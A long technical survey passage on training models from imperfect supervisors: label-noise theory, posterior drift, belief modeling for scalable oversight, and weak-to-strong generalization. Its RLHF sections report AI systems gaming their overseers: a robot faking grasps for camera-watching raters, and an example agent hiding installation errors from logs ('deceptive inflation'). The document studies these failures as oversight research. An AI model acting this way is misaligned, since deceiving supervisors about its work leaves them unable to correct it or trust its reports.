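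None of these figures carries over directly to language models. With d = 100, β = 1 and γ = 2, a million drifted labels are worth about 770,000 clean ones. But the outer exponent is so small that, with α = 1, even a million clean labels reduce the guaranteed excess error by only about a quarter compared with a single label. Guarantees this general are nearly vacuous in high dimensions, so a student that learns well from a million labels must be using structure that the theory leaves out.

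Questions with definite answers also fit awkwardly. For these questions, η_Q is always 0 or 1, so its distance from ½ is always ½, and the exponent γ can be absorbed into the constant C. The second inequality then requires only that the supervisor beat a coin toss by some fixed margin on every question. The smoothness condition lets η_Q change from 0 to 1 only across a gap that contains no problems.

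For such questions, counting votes shows more clearly how many more labels a developer needs when labelers are less accurate. If each labeler is right with probability 80%, a developer needs 13 independent labels for the majority to be right more than 99% of the time. At 55%, the developer needs about 540, and at 50% or below, no number is enough.

### Errors that leave the best classifier unchanged

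Research on label noise has also identified conditions under which labeling errors are harmless. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) let the chance of a flipped label vary from problem to problem. They prove that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones if the flip probability is always below one half and, on any given problem, doesn't depend on the true label.

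They also bound the error of an imperfect student. If ρ is the largest flip probability on any problem, the student's excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on noisy ones. For the noisy questions in the running example, ρ is 0.2 and the factor is about 1.7. If ρ were 0.49, the factor would be 50, even if only a handful of problems had labels that unreliable. A second bound depends less on the worst problems, but it tightens more slowly as the student fits the noisy labels better.

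The result holds only for a cut-off of one half, but a cautious developer might want to accept a proof only if it is at least 90% likely to be valid. The matching cut-off is 88.4% approval if reviewers err 2% of the time, and 74% if they err 20% of the time. A single approval threshold would therefore be too strict for some proofs or too lenient for others, and the developer would have to estimate the reviewers' error rate on each proof to set the right one. Menon and colleagues conclude that their result doesn't extend to performance measures that use other cut-offs.

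Supervisors may also be better at recognising one kind of answer than the other. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, allow for this by giving each problem two error rates. Write ρ₁(x) for the probability of mislabeling x when the true label is yes, and ρ₀(x) for the probability when it is no. The best classifier stays the same if, for essentially every problem that isn't an exact toss-up, ρ₀(x) + ρ₁(x) < 1 and

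(ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)) / [(2η(x) − 1)(1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x))] < 1

where η(x) is the true probability of "yes". When the answer is definitely yes, η(x) is 1 and the condition reduces to ρ₁(x) < ½. The labels only have to be right more often than not.

Labels must be more reliable when the correct answer is a close call. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of real flaws and wrongly report a flaw in 10% of sound proofs, so they are usually right about both kinds. If 60% of the proofs matching a certain description are flawed, the reviewers report a flaw in only 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46% of them, and a student that follows the more common label will call these proofs sound. The left-hand side of the condition is 0.2/(0.2 × 0.6), or about 1.7. If 90% of the proofs were flawed, it would be about 0.4, and the student would answer correctly.

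Whether supposedly harmless errors do harm also depends on the student. In a simulation, Cannings and colleagues flipped each training label with probability 30%. One class made up a tenth of the data, and the best possible classifier had an error rate of 7.0%. The error rates of a nearest-neighbour method and a support vector machine approached 7.0% as the training data grew. The error rate of linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, stayed higher, partly because the method estimates how common each class is and the flips made the rare class appear to be 34% of the data. Flexible students recover from random errors more easily, but their flexibility also lets them learn a supervisor's systematic errors.

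### The traps that voting can't fix

Trap questions violate all of these conditions, since labelers get them wrong 70% of the time. With five labels per question, the majority is right on a noisy question with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

The same calculation for a trap gives 0.163. Over all hard questions, the majority is right with probability 0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.163 = 0.786.

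A developer who knew only that single labels were right 70% of the time, and assumed that every question was equally hard, would expect a majority vote of five labels to be right 84% of the time and accuracy to approach 100% as labels were added. Accuracy instead approaches 80%, because labelers usually get the trap questions wrong. Going from one label to five adds almost nine percentage points, and all the labels after that add less than a point and a half in the long run.

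A student can reach the same ceiling as the endless vote without any voting, because with enough single labels on similar questions it learns which answer the supervisor is more likely to give. It scores 80% on the answer key after training on labels that are 70% accurate. A developer without an answer key could easily mistake this improvement on the supervisor for steady progress towards the truth.

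The accuracy ceiling would be 95% if traps were 5% of the hard questions, and 60% if they were 40%. A single trap breaks the assumption that the boundary is shared, but a small share of traps lowers the ceiling only slightly. Whether concept shift is a serious concern therefore depends on how common traps are, and we can't determine that from theory.

### Letting the boundary move

A developer who has some true answers to hard questions can drop the shared boundary. Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, assume that a simple correction turns the source's regression function into the target's:

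logit η_Q(x) = logit η_P(x) + b · u(x)

The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), u(x) is a short list of features that the developer chooses, and b is a list of unknown coefficients. The method first estimates η_P from the plentiful supervisor labels. Then it holds that estimate fixed, fits b to the few true labels by logistic regression, and predicts yes wherever the corrected probability exceeds one half.

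The proofs that hide a gap behind "clearly" show how this might work. Here "yes" means that a proof is flawed, and the single feature is 1 if the word appears. Among proofs with the word, suppose reviewers report a flaw in 30% of the flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones, and the student can use other features to tell the two groups apart. Adding 1.5 to the student's logit raises its probability of "yes" from 30% to 66% for the flawed proofs and from 5% to 19% for the sound ones, so it now answers correctly on both. The true labels are needed only to estimate that one number, rather than the whole rule for checking proofs.

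This correction would not work in the running example if the traps misled people in both directions. The supervisor's probability of "yes" would be 0.3 on traps where the correct answer is yes and 0.7 where it is no, so one coefficient on a "trap" feature would have to raise the logit in the first case and lower it in the second, which it can't do. The developer would have to know which way each trap misleads, or choose a correction that reverses the supervisor's answer instead of shifting it.

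Maity and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the excess error of their method is at most

(r_m √(log n) + √(k/n))^(1+α)

where r_m is the error in estimating the supervisor's rule from m labels, n is the number of true labels and k is the number of features in the correction. A matching lower limit, without the logarithm, holds under standard smoothness conditions. With one feature and 400 true labels, the second term is only 0.05, however complicated the underlying task is. But the true labels have to be there, and every kind of hard problem has to occur in the supervisor's data. The method's main application was to predict ten-year mortality among people of Asian ancestry in Britain by adjusting a model trained on the much larger group of European ancestry. In that setting the true labels come with time, since everyone eventually learns who has died. Nobody can count on that for a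 proof that no expert can check.

Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, correct the boundary directly, for instance by sliding or rotating it, and use true labels to decide how to move it. They set aside half of the true labels to test the moved boundary against the original one and one learned from true labels alone, then keep whichever makes the fewest mistakes. This comparison guards against negative transfer, where the source data make the student worse. A developer could use this step with any model of the shift, provided the reserved labels include enough traps.

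### When only the ranking survives

If there are no true labels, a weaker assumption can still support a weaker goal. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (Scott, 2018) keeps the strictly increasing link φ but drops the requirement that φ(½) = ½. It also lets p(x) change, and calls the combination "covariate shift with posterior drift". Reviewers who are consistently too lenient fit this model. They may report a flaw only 40% of the time when the true probability is 60%, as long as they report flaws more often in proofs that are more likely to have them.

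An increasing link preserves order, so ranking problems by the supervisor's probability also ranks them by the true one. Scott uses this for what he calls the controlled discovery rate, where the goal is to find the most true positives while flagging no more than a set fraction of the test problems. The developer estimates η_P from supervisor labels, ranks the unlabeled hard problems by it, and flags from the top until the quota is reached. This method needs no importance weights, and the easy and hard distributions can be very different as long as every hard problem lies within the range of the training data. It suits a laboratory that can have experts check, say, the most suspicious 10% of a model's outputs. It doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because the link can still move the point where "yes" becomes the more probable label.

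Taken literally, the link means that questions with definite answers can't differ in difficulty. Every question whose answer is yes has η_Q(x) = 1, and φ(1) is a single number, so the supervisor would have to be equally accurate on all of them. The running example violates this requirement even without traps, because labelers are right 98% of the time on easy questions and 80% on noisy ones.

The ranking is more robust than the assumption. Suppose the answer is yes for half of each kind of hard question. If we rank the questions by the supervisor's probability of "yes", the noisy questions whose answer is yes come first, at 0.8, and make up 40% of the total. The traps whose answer is no come next, at 0.7. A developer who flags the top 40% or fewer therefore flags none wrongly, despite the traps. But if labelers were right on traps only 10% of the time, the traps whose answer is no would move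 to the top, at 0.9, and the first 10% of flagged questions would all be wrong.

### Recording who gave each label

Most large sets of labels mix several sources, and developers often pool them without recording the source of each label. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, prove that this raises the lowest achievable error when the sources have different best classifiers. They call each source a domain, which can be a single annotator, and compare students given only the problem with students also given some information about the domain. They show that this information never raises the lowest achievable error, and that it reduces it by at least the average confidence of the informed student's answers, counting only the cases where the two students disagree. Confidence here is the gap in probability between the informed student's first and second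 choices.

Suppose the correct answer to a trap is yes, and a supervisor labels it yes with probability 0.3 while an expert does so with probability 0.9. The supervisor provides 80% of the labels. In the pooled data, the probability of a yes label is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, so the pooled student predicts no and mispredicts 42% of the labels. A student given the source of each label predicts no for the supervisor and yes for the expert, and mispredicts 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26, or 26%. The difference of 16 points equals the theorem's lower bound, because the students disagree only on the expert's 20% of labels, where the confidence is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

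A student that distinguishes between its sources has a practical advantage, even though predicting labels isn't the developer's real aim. The developer can ask it how the expert would answer, and on this trap it will say yes, while the pooled student says no whichever source it is asked about. To learn how the sources differ on traps, the student still needs expert labels on traps, or on questions similar enough for the pattern to carry over.

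When the sources share a boundary, pooling does no such damage given enough data, because if every source is more likely than not to give the right answer, so is any mixture of them. Zhu and colleagues think something similar explains why pooling is so hard to beat on standard image benchmarks, where a single classifier does well in every domain. The farm and forest experiment suggests that the source can still matter when data is limited.

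### Difficulty changes the problems and the labels together

Strict posterior drift describes how the labeled hard set differs from the answer key, but it leaves out the easy problems, where supervision usually begins. As problems get harder, p(x) changes and the supervisor's labels get worse.

Cai and Wei's formal conditions are a little looser than the definition. They allow the two distributions of problems to differ, as long as both cover the same region and their densities there stay between fixed positive limits. Moderate changes in the mix of problems are therefore allowed. The conditions fail when the easy set contains no problems like the hard ones, and so do the guarantees for importance weighting and Scott's model.

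More seriously, these models don't connect the change in the problems to the change in the labels. C and γ have to hold for every problem, so when answers are definite, a supervisor who is right 98% of the time on most questions and 51% on a few gets the same worst-case guarantee as one who is right 51% of the time on all of them. The models leave out the fact that labels become less trustworthy as the problems get harder, which is often the one thing a developer does know.

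The model also doesn't cover the choice between the two kinds of training data. In the running example, a student trained on unlimited supervisor labels for hard questions reaches 80% on them. If a student trained only on easy questions would score 60% on the hard ones, the supervisor's labels are well worth adding despite their mistakes. If it would score 90%, adding many of them makes it worse, because it would learn wrong answers to traps that it had been getting right.

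## Supervisors whose beliefs distort the truth

Posterior drift describes how far the supervisor's labels stray from the truth, but not why. Sometimes the supervisor has the right values but a false belief about what happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports on agents trained by people who watched two video clips at a time and picked the better one. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips approved because they wanted a grasp and mistakenly believed they saw one.

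*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) builds a theory on this observation. It treats feedback as a correct valuation of what the supervisor believes happened. A learner that knows those beliefs can infer the supervisor's values from the feedback, then apply those values to what really happened. OpenAI instead corrected the belief itself, by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that people could judge depth. Correcting the belief is better where possible, but someone has to notice the illusion first and know how to dispel it.

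### From beliefs to feedback

Let x now stand for something an AI did, whether a single answer or a long series of actions. Lang and Forré describe x by its features, the properties that bear on its value. The true feature map gives the features that x really has, written t(x) here. The belief map gives the features that the supervisor thinks x has after seeing whatever they see of it, written s(x). If v lists the value the supervisor places on each feature, then

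true value = v · t(x)

feedback = v · s(x)

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its value and adding up the results. Both lines contain the same v. In the language of labeling rules, S is T applied to the wrong input. Describing every case by what the supervisor believes about it therefore turns the concept shift into a covariate shift, from believed features to true ones.

People usually compare cases instead of scoring them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an earlier paper on supervisors who see only part of what happens, assume that the supervisor prefers x to x′ with probability

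1 / (1 + exp(−β[v · s(x) − v · s(x′)]))

The parameter β measures how consistently the supervisor picks the case they believe is better. With β = 1 and a difference in believed value of 1, they pick it 73% of the time. Enough comparisons therefore reveal the difference in believed value exactly, but they don't correct the systematic errors in s(x).

Even with unlimited feedback and knowledge of both maps, the learner may be unable to work out v. If some list of numbers w satisfies w · s(x) = 0 for every x, then v and v + w produce identical feedback but give true values for x that differ by w · t(x). The set of all such differences is the ambiguity. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ambiguity is zero, so that whatever the feedback leaves undetermined about v doesn't affect the true value of any case. If the developer can't rule out any v in advance, this happens exactly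 when every t(x) is a weighted sum of believed feature lists.

### "Is correct" and "looks correct"

Suppose an answer has two features, "is correct" and "looks correct", each equal to 1 or 0. A supervisor values only correctness, so v = (1, 0), but is gullible and thinks an answer is correct exactly when it looks correct.

| Answer | True features | Believed features | Feedback | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
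| Polished and right | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Polished and wrong | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Clumsy and right | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Clumsy and wrong | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

From the feedback, the learner can infer only that the two values add up to 1, even if it knows that the supervisor is gullible. A supervisor who cared only about appearances, with v = (0, 1), would have given the same feedback. Adding any multiple w of (1, −1) to v leaves the feedback unchanged, but it can change the true value of a polished wrong answer by any amount.

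Now make the supervisor a little less sure. They think that polished answers are correct with probability 90% and clumsy ones with probability 20%, so the believed features are (0.9, 1) and (0.2, 0). The feedback is 0.9 for every polished answer and 0.2 for every clumsy one. Writing v = (a, b), the learner has two equations:

0.9a + b = 0.9

0.2a = 0.2

The only solution is now a = 1 and b = 0. This supervisor still can't tell a right answer from an equally polished wrong one, but the learner recovers the true values exactly because the supervisor's confidence that an answer is correct varies separately from the answer's polish.

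The recovery depends on scores with a fixed zero. If the supervisor only compares answers, the learner observes only the difference between 0.9 and 0.2, which gives one equation for two unknowns. A third type of answer would resolve this ambiguity. If the supervisor thinks that polished answers with a reference are correct with probability 99%, and places no value on the reference itself, the extra 0.09 in believed value can only come from correctness, so a = 1.

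Completeness therefore depends on how varied the supervisor's beliefs are, not on how accurate they are. A supervisor who wrongly thinks a polished, correct answer is mistaken holds the belief (0, 1) and scores the answer 0. A learner that accounts for the mistake gets as much information from this score as from the score for a real error that the supervisor correctly spots.

### Learning without a belief model

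In an appendix, Lang and Forré use the same notation for two approaches that don't model beliefs. One, the covariate-shift view, collects feedback only on cases the supervisor understands, where s(x) = t(x), so the feedback is v · t(x). This feedback determines the value of every weighted sum of the understood cases' feature lists. The learner therefore recovers the true values of all cases if and only if every case's feature list is such a weighted sum, or in other words lies in the span of the understood ones. Lang and Forré state this condition for the features of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as a language model.

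If the supervisor understands both polished right answers, (1, 1), and clumsy right answers, (1, 0), the learner can value polished wrong answers correctly without having seen one, because their vector, (0, 1), is the first minus the second. Importance weighting could not do this, because the easy data contain no polished wrong answers. If the supervisor understands only polished right answers and clumsy wrong ones, the span contains only multiples of (1, 1). A learner that picks the smallest values consistent with the feedback would then choose v = (½, ½), which gives polished wrong answers half the credit of polished right ones.

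The extrapolation works because values add up. But a supervisor might reasonably think a polished wrong answer is worse than a clumsy wrong one, since it is more likely to mislead someone. Representing that judgment requires a third feature, "polished and wrong", which no understood right answer has. The span condition then fails, and the easy cases give no information about how bad such answers are.

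The other approach collects feedback on everything and treats it as correct. With enough data, the learner then recovers v · s(x), the supervisor's mistaken valuation, which is the failure described by the concept-shift view. From the gullible supervisor, it learns to give full marks to every polished wrong answer.

A correct belief model requires no stronger conditions than easy-only training. If the cases the supervisor understands span all the others, the supervisor's beliefs do too, because they include those cases. The converse can fail, as with the hesitant supervisor, whose beliefs can span all the cases even though they may not fully understand any of them. But easy-only training requires the developer to know only which cases the supervisor gets right. When those cases span the rest and feedback on them is plentiful, modeling beliefs about the remaining cases only adds a possible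 source of error.

### What training on appearances rewards

An AI trained on the mistaken valuation has an incentive to increase the error. Lang and colleagues analyse this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method in which a developer fits a model of the supervisor's preferences and trains the AI to score well on it. In their setting, the AI sees everything, but the supervisor sees only observations, such as a log file.

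In one of their examples, an AI installs graphics software and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. An empty log may mean that the AI skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. To use invented numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −6, a hidden failure −8 and skipping 0, and half of all attempts succeed. Showing errors is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average, and hiding them is worth 1. But suppose a supervisor who sees an empty log thinks a hidden failure is only 25% likely. They value the empty log at −2, so hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the AI learns to hide them. It would learn to show them only if the supervisor thought a hidden failure was more than 75% likely.

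Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. A policy, or way of choosing actions, shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a reference policy, it looks better to the supervisor and makes the supervisor overestimate more on average. Here the average overestimate rises from 0 to 3.

Suspicious supervisors cause a different failure called overjustification, in which a policy reduces the supervisor's average underestimate but is worth less than the reference policy. In a second example, the default log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and the AI can switch on a long log that the supervisor would prefer not to read. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, doing nothing is worth 0, and reading the long log subtracts 2. A supervisor who sees an empty log thinks it equally likely that the installation succeeded or that the AI did nothing, so they value a silent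 success at 5 and a documented one at 8. The AI therefore produces the long log, and the supervisor ends up with 8 instead of 10.

If the policy that looks best isn't the best and the best policy doesn't look best, at least one of these failures must occur, provided the events fully determine the observations. How good a policy looks equals its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. A policy that looks better than the best one but is worth less must therefore have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate. The result also covers direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the AI on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model. The AI even has an incentive to hide bad luck and to spend effort revealing good luck.

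These failures would not occur if the supervisor knew exactly which policy the AI was following and reasoned perfectly about it. A supervisor who knew that the AI always hides errors would interpret an empty log as a sign of failure and value the policy correctly. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. The policy changes during training, so an interpretation of empty logs that was sensible at the start can be badly wrong by the end.

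### How well must the developer know the beliefs?

Lang and colleagues tested the remedy on four versions of these installation tasks. They simulated the human and gave the learner the simulated human's exact beliefs and choice probabilities. The learner found the best policy in three of the four versions when it used the beliefs, and in none when it ignored them.

Two of the three successes came in the task with the optional long log, where the ambiguity is zero. To determine the values there, the learner needs both the beliefs and the assumption that a series of events is worth the sum of the rewards for its individual states. In the graphics task, some ambiguity remains because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI redirected errors, so the learner can infer only an average of the two values from the feedback. The learner hid errors in one version and chose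 correctly in the other, which Lang and colleagues put down to luck. They also construct a case in which some values that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behavior than ignoring the beliefs would. The experiment confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about real supervisors, whose beliefs nobody can look up.

A developer can't infer those beliefs from feedback alone. A supervisor who gives full marks to a polished wrong answer could value correctness and have been fooled, or could value polish and know the answer is wrong. If we can assume any beliefs we like, we can interpret almost any pattern of feedback as a correct valuation of something. The assumption that supervisors correctly value what they believe happened therefore rules out little until a developer has independent evidence of those beliefs, for instance from asking supervisors what they think happened.

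Lang and colleagues prove that, when the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But their bound on the errors in the values can be large when the beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity. For example, suppose the hesitant supervisor thinks that clumsy answers are correct with probability 20%, but the developer assumes 50%. The equation for clumsy answers becomes 0.5a = 0.2, which gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.54. The learner now scores a polished wrong answer at 0.54 and a clumsy right one at 0.4, so it prefers the wrong one. If the real figure were 2%, assuming 5% would have the same effect, despite an error of only three percentage points.

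A person may believe the right things about an answer and still label it badly because they weigh those things badly. Lang and colleagues concede that their model of how people choose is false in practice. They call it optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad as the ones they derive.

Other researchers have changed different parts of the standard model. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for turning differences in value into choice probabilities, to represent annotators' knowledge and judgment. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have since developed a theory of the supervisor's beliefs in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the learner computes beliefs from a learned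 model of the environment and relates people's preferences to those beliefs. This helps when a single observation leaves out relevant history, but the beliefs are those of a careful observer with that model, so the theory doesn't account for a supervisor's illusions.

### Covering the beliefs without knowing them

Lang and Forré's own answer is to ask for less than the exact belief model. The developer chooses a larger set of features, with a true feature map t′(x) and a belief map s′(x). This larger model covers the supervisor's if one fixed linear translation A recovers both of the original maps:

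t(x) = A t′(x) and s(x) = A s′(x)

Any values v on the original features then correspond to some values v′ on the larger set that give the same feedback and the same true value for every x. If the larger model is also complete, every v′ that reproduces the feedback yields the correct true values, so the developer can fit v′ without finding A. The developer no longer needs to know which features the supervisor has in mind, as long as the larger set can express them.

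A larger set makes covering easier and completeness harder. Suppose the developer splits "is correct" into "right conclusion" and "sound reasoning", each contributing half the value, and the supervisor always believes that an answer has both or neither. The larger model covers the original one, but the feedback determines only the sum of the two new values, so a learner could assign all the value to the conclusion and none to the reasoning. The value of answers that reach the right conclusion by faulty reasoning is then ambiguous again. To resolve this, the developer would need feedback from supervisors who sometimes believe that an answer has one without the other, or a good reason to rule out unequal values.

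Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from foundation models, using their internal representations as the features. This is reasonable because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may well represent both what happened and what a person would think had happened. But the supervisor's concepts must still be linear combinations of the model's features, and the same combination must work for truth and for belief. A model that represented real grasps in one way and imagined grasps in another would not meet this requirement, even if it represented each of them perfectly. With thousands of features, the supervisors' beliefs would also have to vary in thousands of independent ways to guarantee completeness for every case the features can distinguish. Lang and Forré leave experiments to future work, so they give no evidence on whether any existing model meets these conditions.

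The theory also takes t′(x) as given. To mark down a polished wrong answer, the learner must be able to detect that it is wrong. This is easy for the robot hand, because a simulator records whether the hand touches the object. For a proof that no expert can check, the true feature is the label that the developer lacks. A foundation model might represent that feature internally, but extracting it is an unsolved problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge. The belief model can help choose among candidate features. If the foundation model represents both "this proof is valid" and "a reviewer would accept this proof", taking feedback at face value favors the second, but combining it with an accurate account of what reviewers believe can favor the first.

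## Students that correct their supervisor's labels

A developer needs a model of the supervisor's beliefs only if the student would otherwise learn the supervisor's mistakes. In the running example, a student with unlimited labels for hard questions gets only 80% of them right because it learns to repeat the supervisor's wrong answers to traps. That calculation assumes the student has no prior tendencies and can fit any pattern in the labels. A pretrained model already has ways of grouping problems, and it may put a trap in the same group as questions that the supervisor answers correctly. It would then tend to use the same approach for the whole group, and it would learn the correct approach because most of the group's labels are correct.

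Several theorems guarantee that a student can correct its supervisor's labels, each under its own assumption about the supervisor's errors. Others show that fine-tuning on those labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes.

### Mistakes that are hard to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a supervisor that labels some problems and abstains on the rest. (Hunter Lang is a different researcher from the Lang who studied supervisors' beliefs.) In the main example, the supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and otherwise gives no label. The rule always gives the same review the same label, so applying it again can't correct its mistakes.

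A student might succeed in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, it is more accurate than the supervisor on the reviews the supervisor labeled, which is success under posterior drift. In coverage expansion, it also does well on reviews the supervisor left unlabeled. This is success under covariate shift if the labels it trained on were all correct, and under both shifts if some were wrong. Importance weighting can't help with coverage expansion, because the labeled and unlabeled reviews don't overlap.

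Both guarantees depend on which problems count as neighbours. A review's neighbours are its paraphrases. A student is robust on a problem if it gives the same answer to the problem and its neighbours.

Take the labeled problems that share one true answer, say yes. Let α be the share that the supervisor mislabels, D the share on which the student contradicts the supervisor, and b the share of the mislabeled problems that the student gets right. With yes-or-no answers, the student's true error rate on these problems is

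error = D + α(1 − 2b)

The developer can observe D but not b, because nobody knows which labels are wrong. The theorem gets a minimum for b from a condition called expansion. Roughly, take any large enough set of correctly labeled problems, making up a share s of all the correctly labeled ones. Its neighbours must include at least a share c·s of the mislabeled ones. If a robust student gets at least three quarters of the correctly labeled problems right, it then gets at least ¾c of the mislabeled ones right too, and

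error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

The full theorem adds a term for problems on which the student isn't robust and requires D to be small enough to guarantee the three quarters. With α = 10%, D = 10% and c = 0.9, the student's error is at most 6.5%.

Suppose again that a reviewer accepts invalid proofs when the word "clearly" hides the gap. If the reviewer catches the same gap once someone rewrites the sentence, a student that gives both versions the same label can't copy the mistake without contradicting a correct label. But if the reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw however the author words the proof, the neighbours of a mislabeled proof are also mislabeled. Then c is 0, and the bound rises to D + α, which is no better than adding the two error rates.

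Cai and Wei's theory requires the supervisor to be right more often than not on every problem. Hunter Lang and colleagues allow the supervisor to be wrong every time on some problems, as long as, for each true answer, it mislabels fewer than half of the problems with that answer. But they require the wrong labels to be scattered among right ones.

Whether a student corrects its supervisor's labels depends on the student's representation. If the supervisor labels text by the words "incredible" and "horrible", a student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words, copy the supervisor perfectly and learn nothing else. Hunter Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on the representations of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. The table gives the student's worst error rates over five training runs.

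| True answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error on unlabeled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected the supervisor on negative reviews but not on positive ones. Estimates of c were also higher for negative reviews, at about 0.85 compared with 0.50 for positive ones. A tighter version of the bound gave 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones. These results are encouraging for the theory, but measuring expansion requires knowing which labels are wrong, so a developer could test the condition on film reviews but not on proofs that nobody can check.

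### Reaching problems without labels

The argument for unlabeled problems is similar. Suppose the student gets a share m of them wrong. By expansion, the neighbours of those mistakes include at least a share cm of the correctly labeled problems, and the neighbours of the rest include at least a share c(1 − m) of the mislabeled ones. A robust student contradicts the supervisor on both groups, so

D ≥ (1 − α)cm + αc(1 − m)

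Rearranging gives

m ≤ (D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

With the same numbers as before, the student gets at most 1.4% of the unlabeled problems wrong if the expansion condition holds for sets that small. The developer has measured D only on labeled problems, so the guarantee extends to problems the supervisor wouldn't label.

It carries over only where those problems have labeled neighbours with the same answer. The odd and even points from the impossibility theorem don't meet this condition, because every point's nearest neighbours have the opposite answer, so no accurate student could be robust. A version of the theorem requires only that the student give most problems the same answer as most of their neighbours. This is more realistic for neural networks, because small changes to the input can often fool them, but the problems must then have many strong links to their neighbours instead of a few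 weak ones.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connect the student's improvement to its disagreement with the supervisor. Their labels are numbers, and they measure error by the average squared difference. The student chooses, from all the rules it can represent, the one closest to the supervisor's labels. The remaining difference between the two is the misfit. Their main theorem is

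student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The result rests on two assumptions. The student must be able to represent the true rule, and the rules it can represent must form a convex set, meaning that averaging any two of them gives another rule in the set. The second assumption holds when a developer trains only the last, linear layer of a network. The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The supervisor's rule, the student's rule and the true rule form a triangle, and convexity makes the angle at the student's rule at least a right angle. The squares of the two sides that meet there, which are the student's error and its disagreement with the supervisor, therefore add up to no more than the square of the third side, which is the supervisor's error.

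Such a student can answer the traps correctly in the running example, where the supervisor is right with probability 0.8 on noisy questions and 0.3 on traps. Suppose the student can distinguish a true yes from a true no, but can't distinguish a trap from a noisy question. It can then learn only how confident to be from the labels. The best fit gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on every hard question.

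| Average squared difference | Noisy questions | Traps | All hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and truth | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Student and supervisor (misfit) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Student and truth | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The gain exactly equals the misfit. Since 0.7 is above one half, the student's preferred answer is correct on every hard question, including the traps. A student that could also recognise traps would match the supervisor on them and get only 80% right. In this model, a student corrects only the supervisor's errors that it can't represent.

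A developer can measure the misfit without any true labels, but it is an unreliable gauge of progress because a large misfit can also mean that the student has learned nothing. If the student could only answer 0.5 to every question, the misfit would double to 0.08, and its error would be 0.25. The theorem doesn't apply to this student because it can't represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues extend the result to students that can only come within a squared distance ε of the truth, with an extra error term proportional to √ε. A finite sample adds another term, which shrinks as the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

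The gain closely tracked the misfit in their experiments on synthetic and real data. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other loss functions, including cross-entropy, which developers normally use for classification. It also partly relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student combine k models and accepting an error term that vanishes as k grows.

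### Fitting every wrong label and still learning

The misfit theorem gives no guarantee for a student that reproduces the supervisor's labels exactly. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that such a student can still be much more accurate than its supervisor. In their model, the supervisor learns from n correct labels and is barely better than random guessing. It then labels m further problems. The student fits all of these labels, right or wrong, but its error rate approaches zero as the data grow, provided m is large enough.

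Each problem in the model is a long list of random features, and the true answer is determined by the sign of one of them. This feature belongs to a small group that varies more than the rest, and the group stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's. The student has more features than labels and chooses the smallest coefficients that fit all the labels, so it favours the features that vary most. The supervisor's labels are weakly correlated with the true feature, and the effect of this correlation adds up over many labels. In what statisticians call benign overfitting, the student also fits the errors in the labels, but their effect is spread thinly across a huge number of minor features and does little harm on new problems.

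If λ is the ratio of true signal to contamination in the student's score, its accuracy is

½ + arctan(λ)/π

This comes to 53% when λ is 0.1, 75% when it is 1 and 97% when it is 10.

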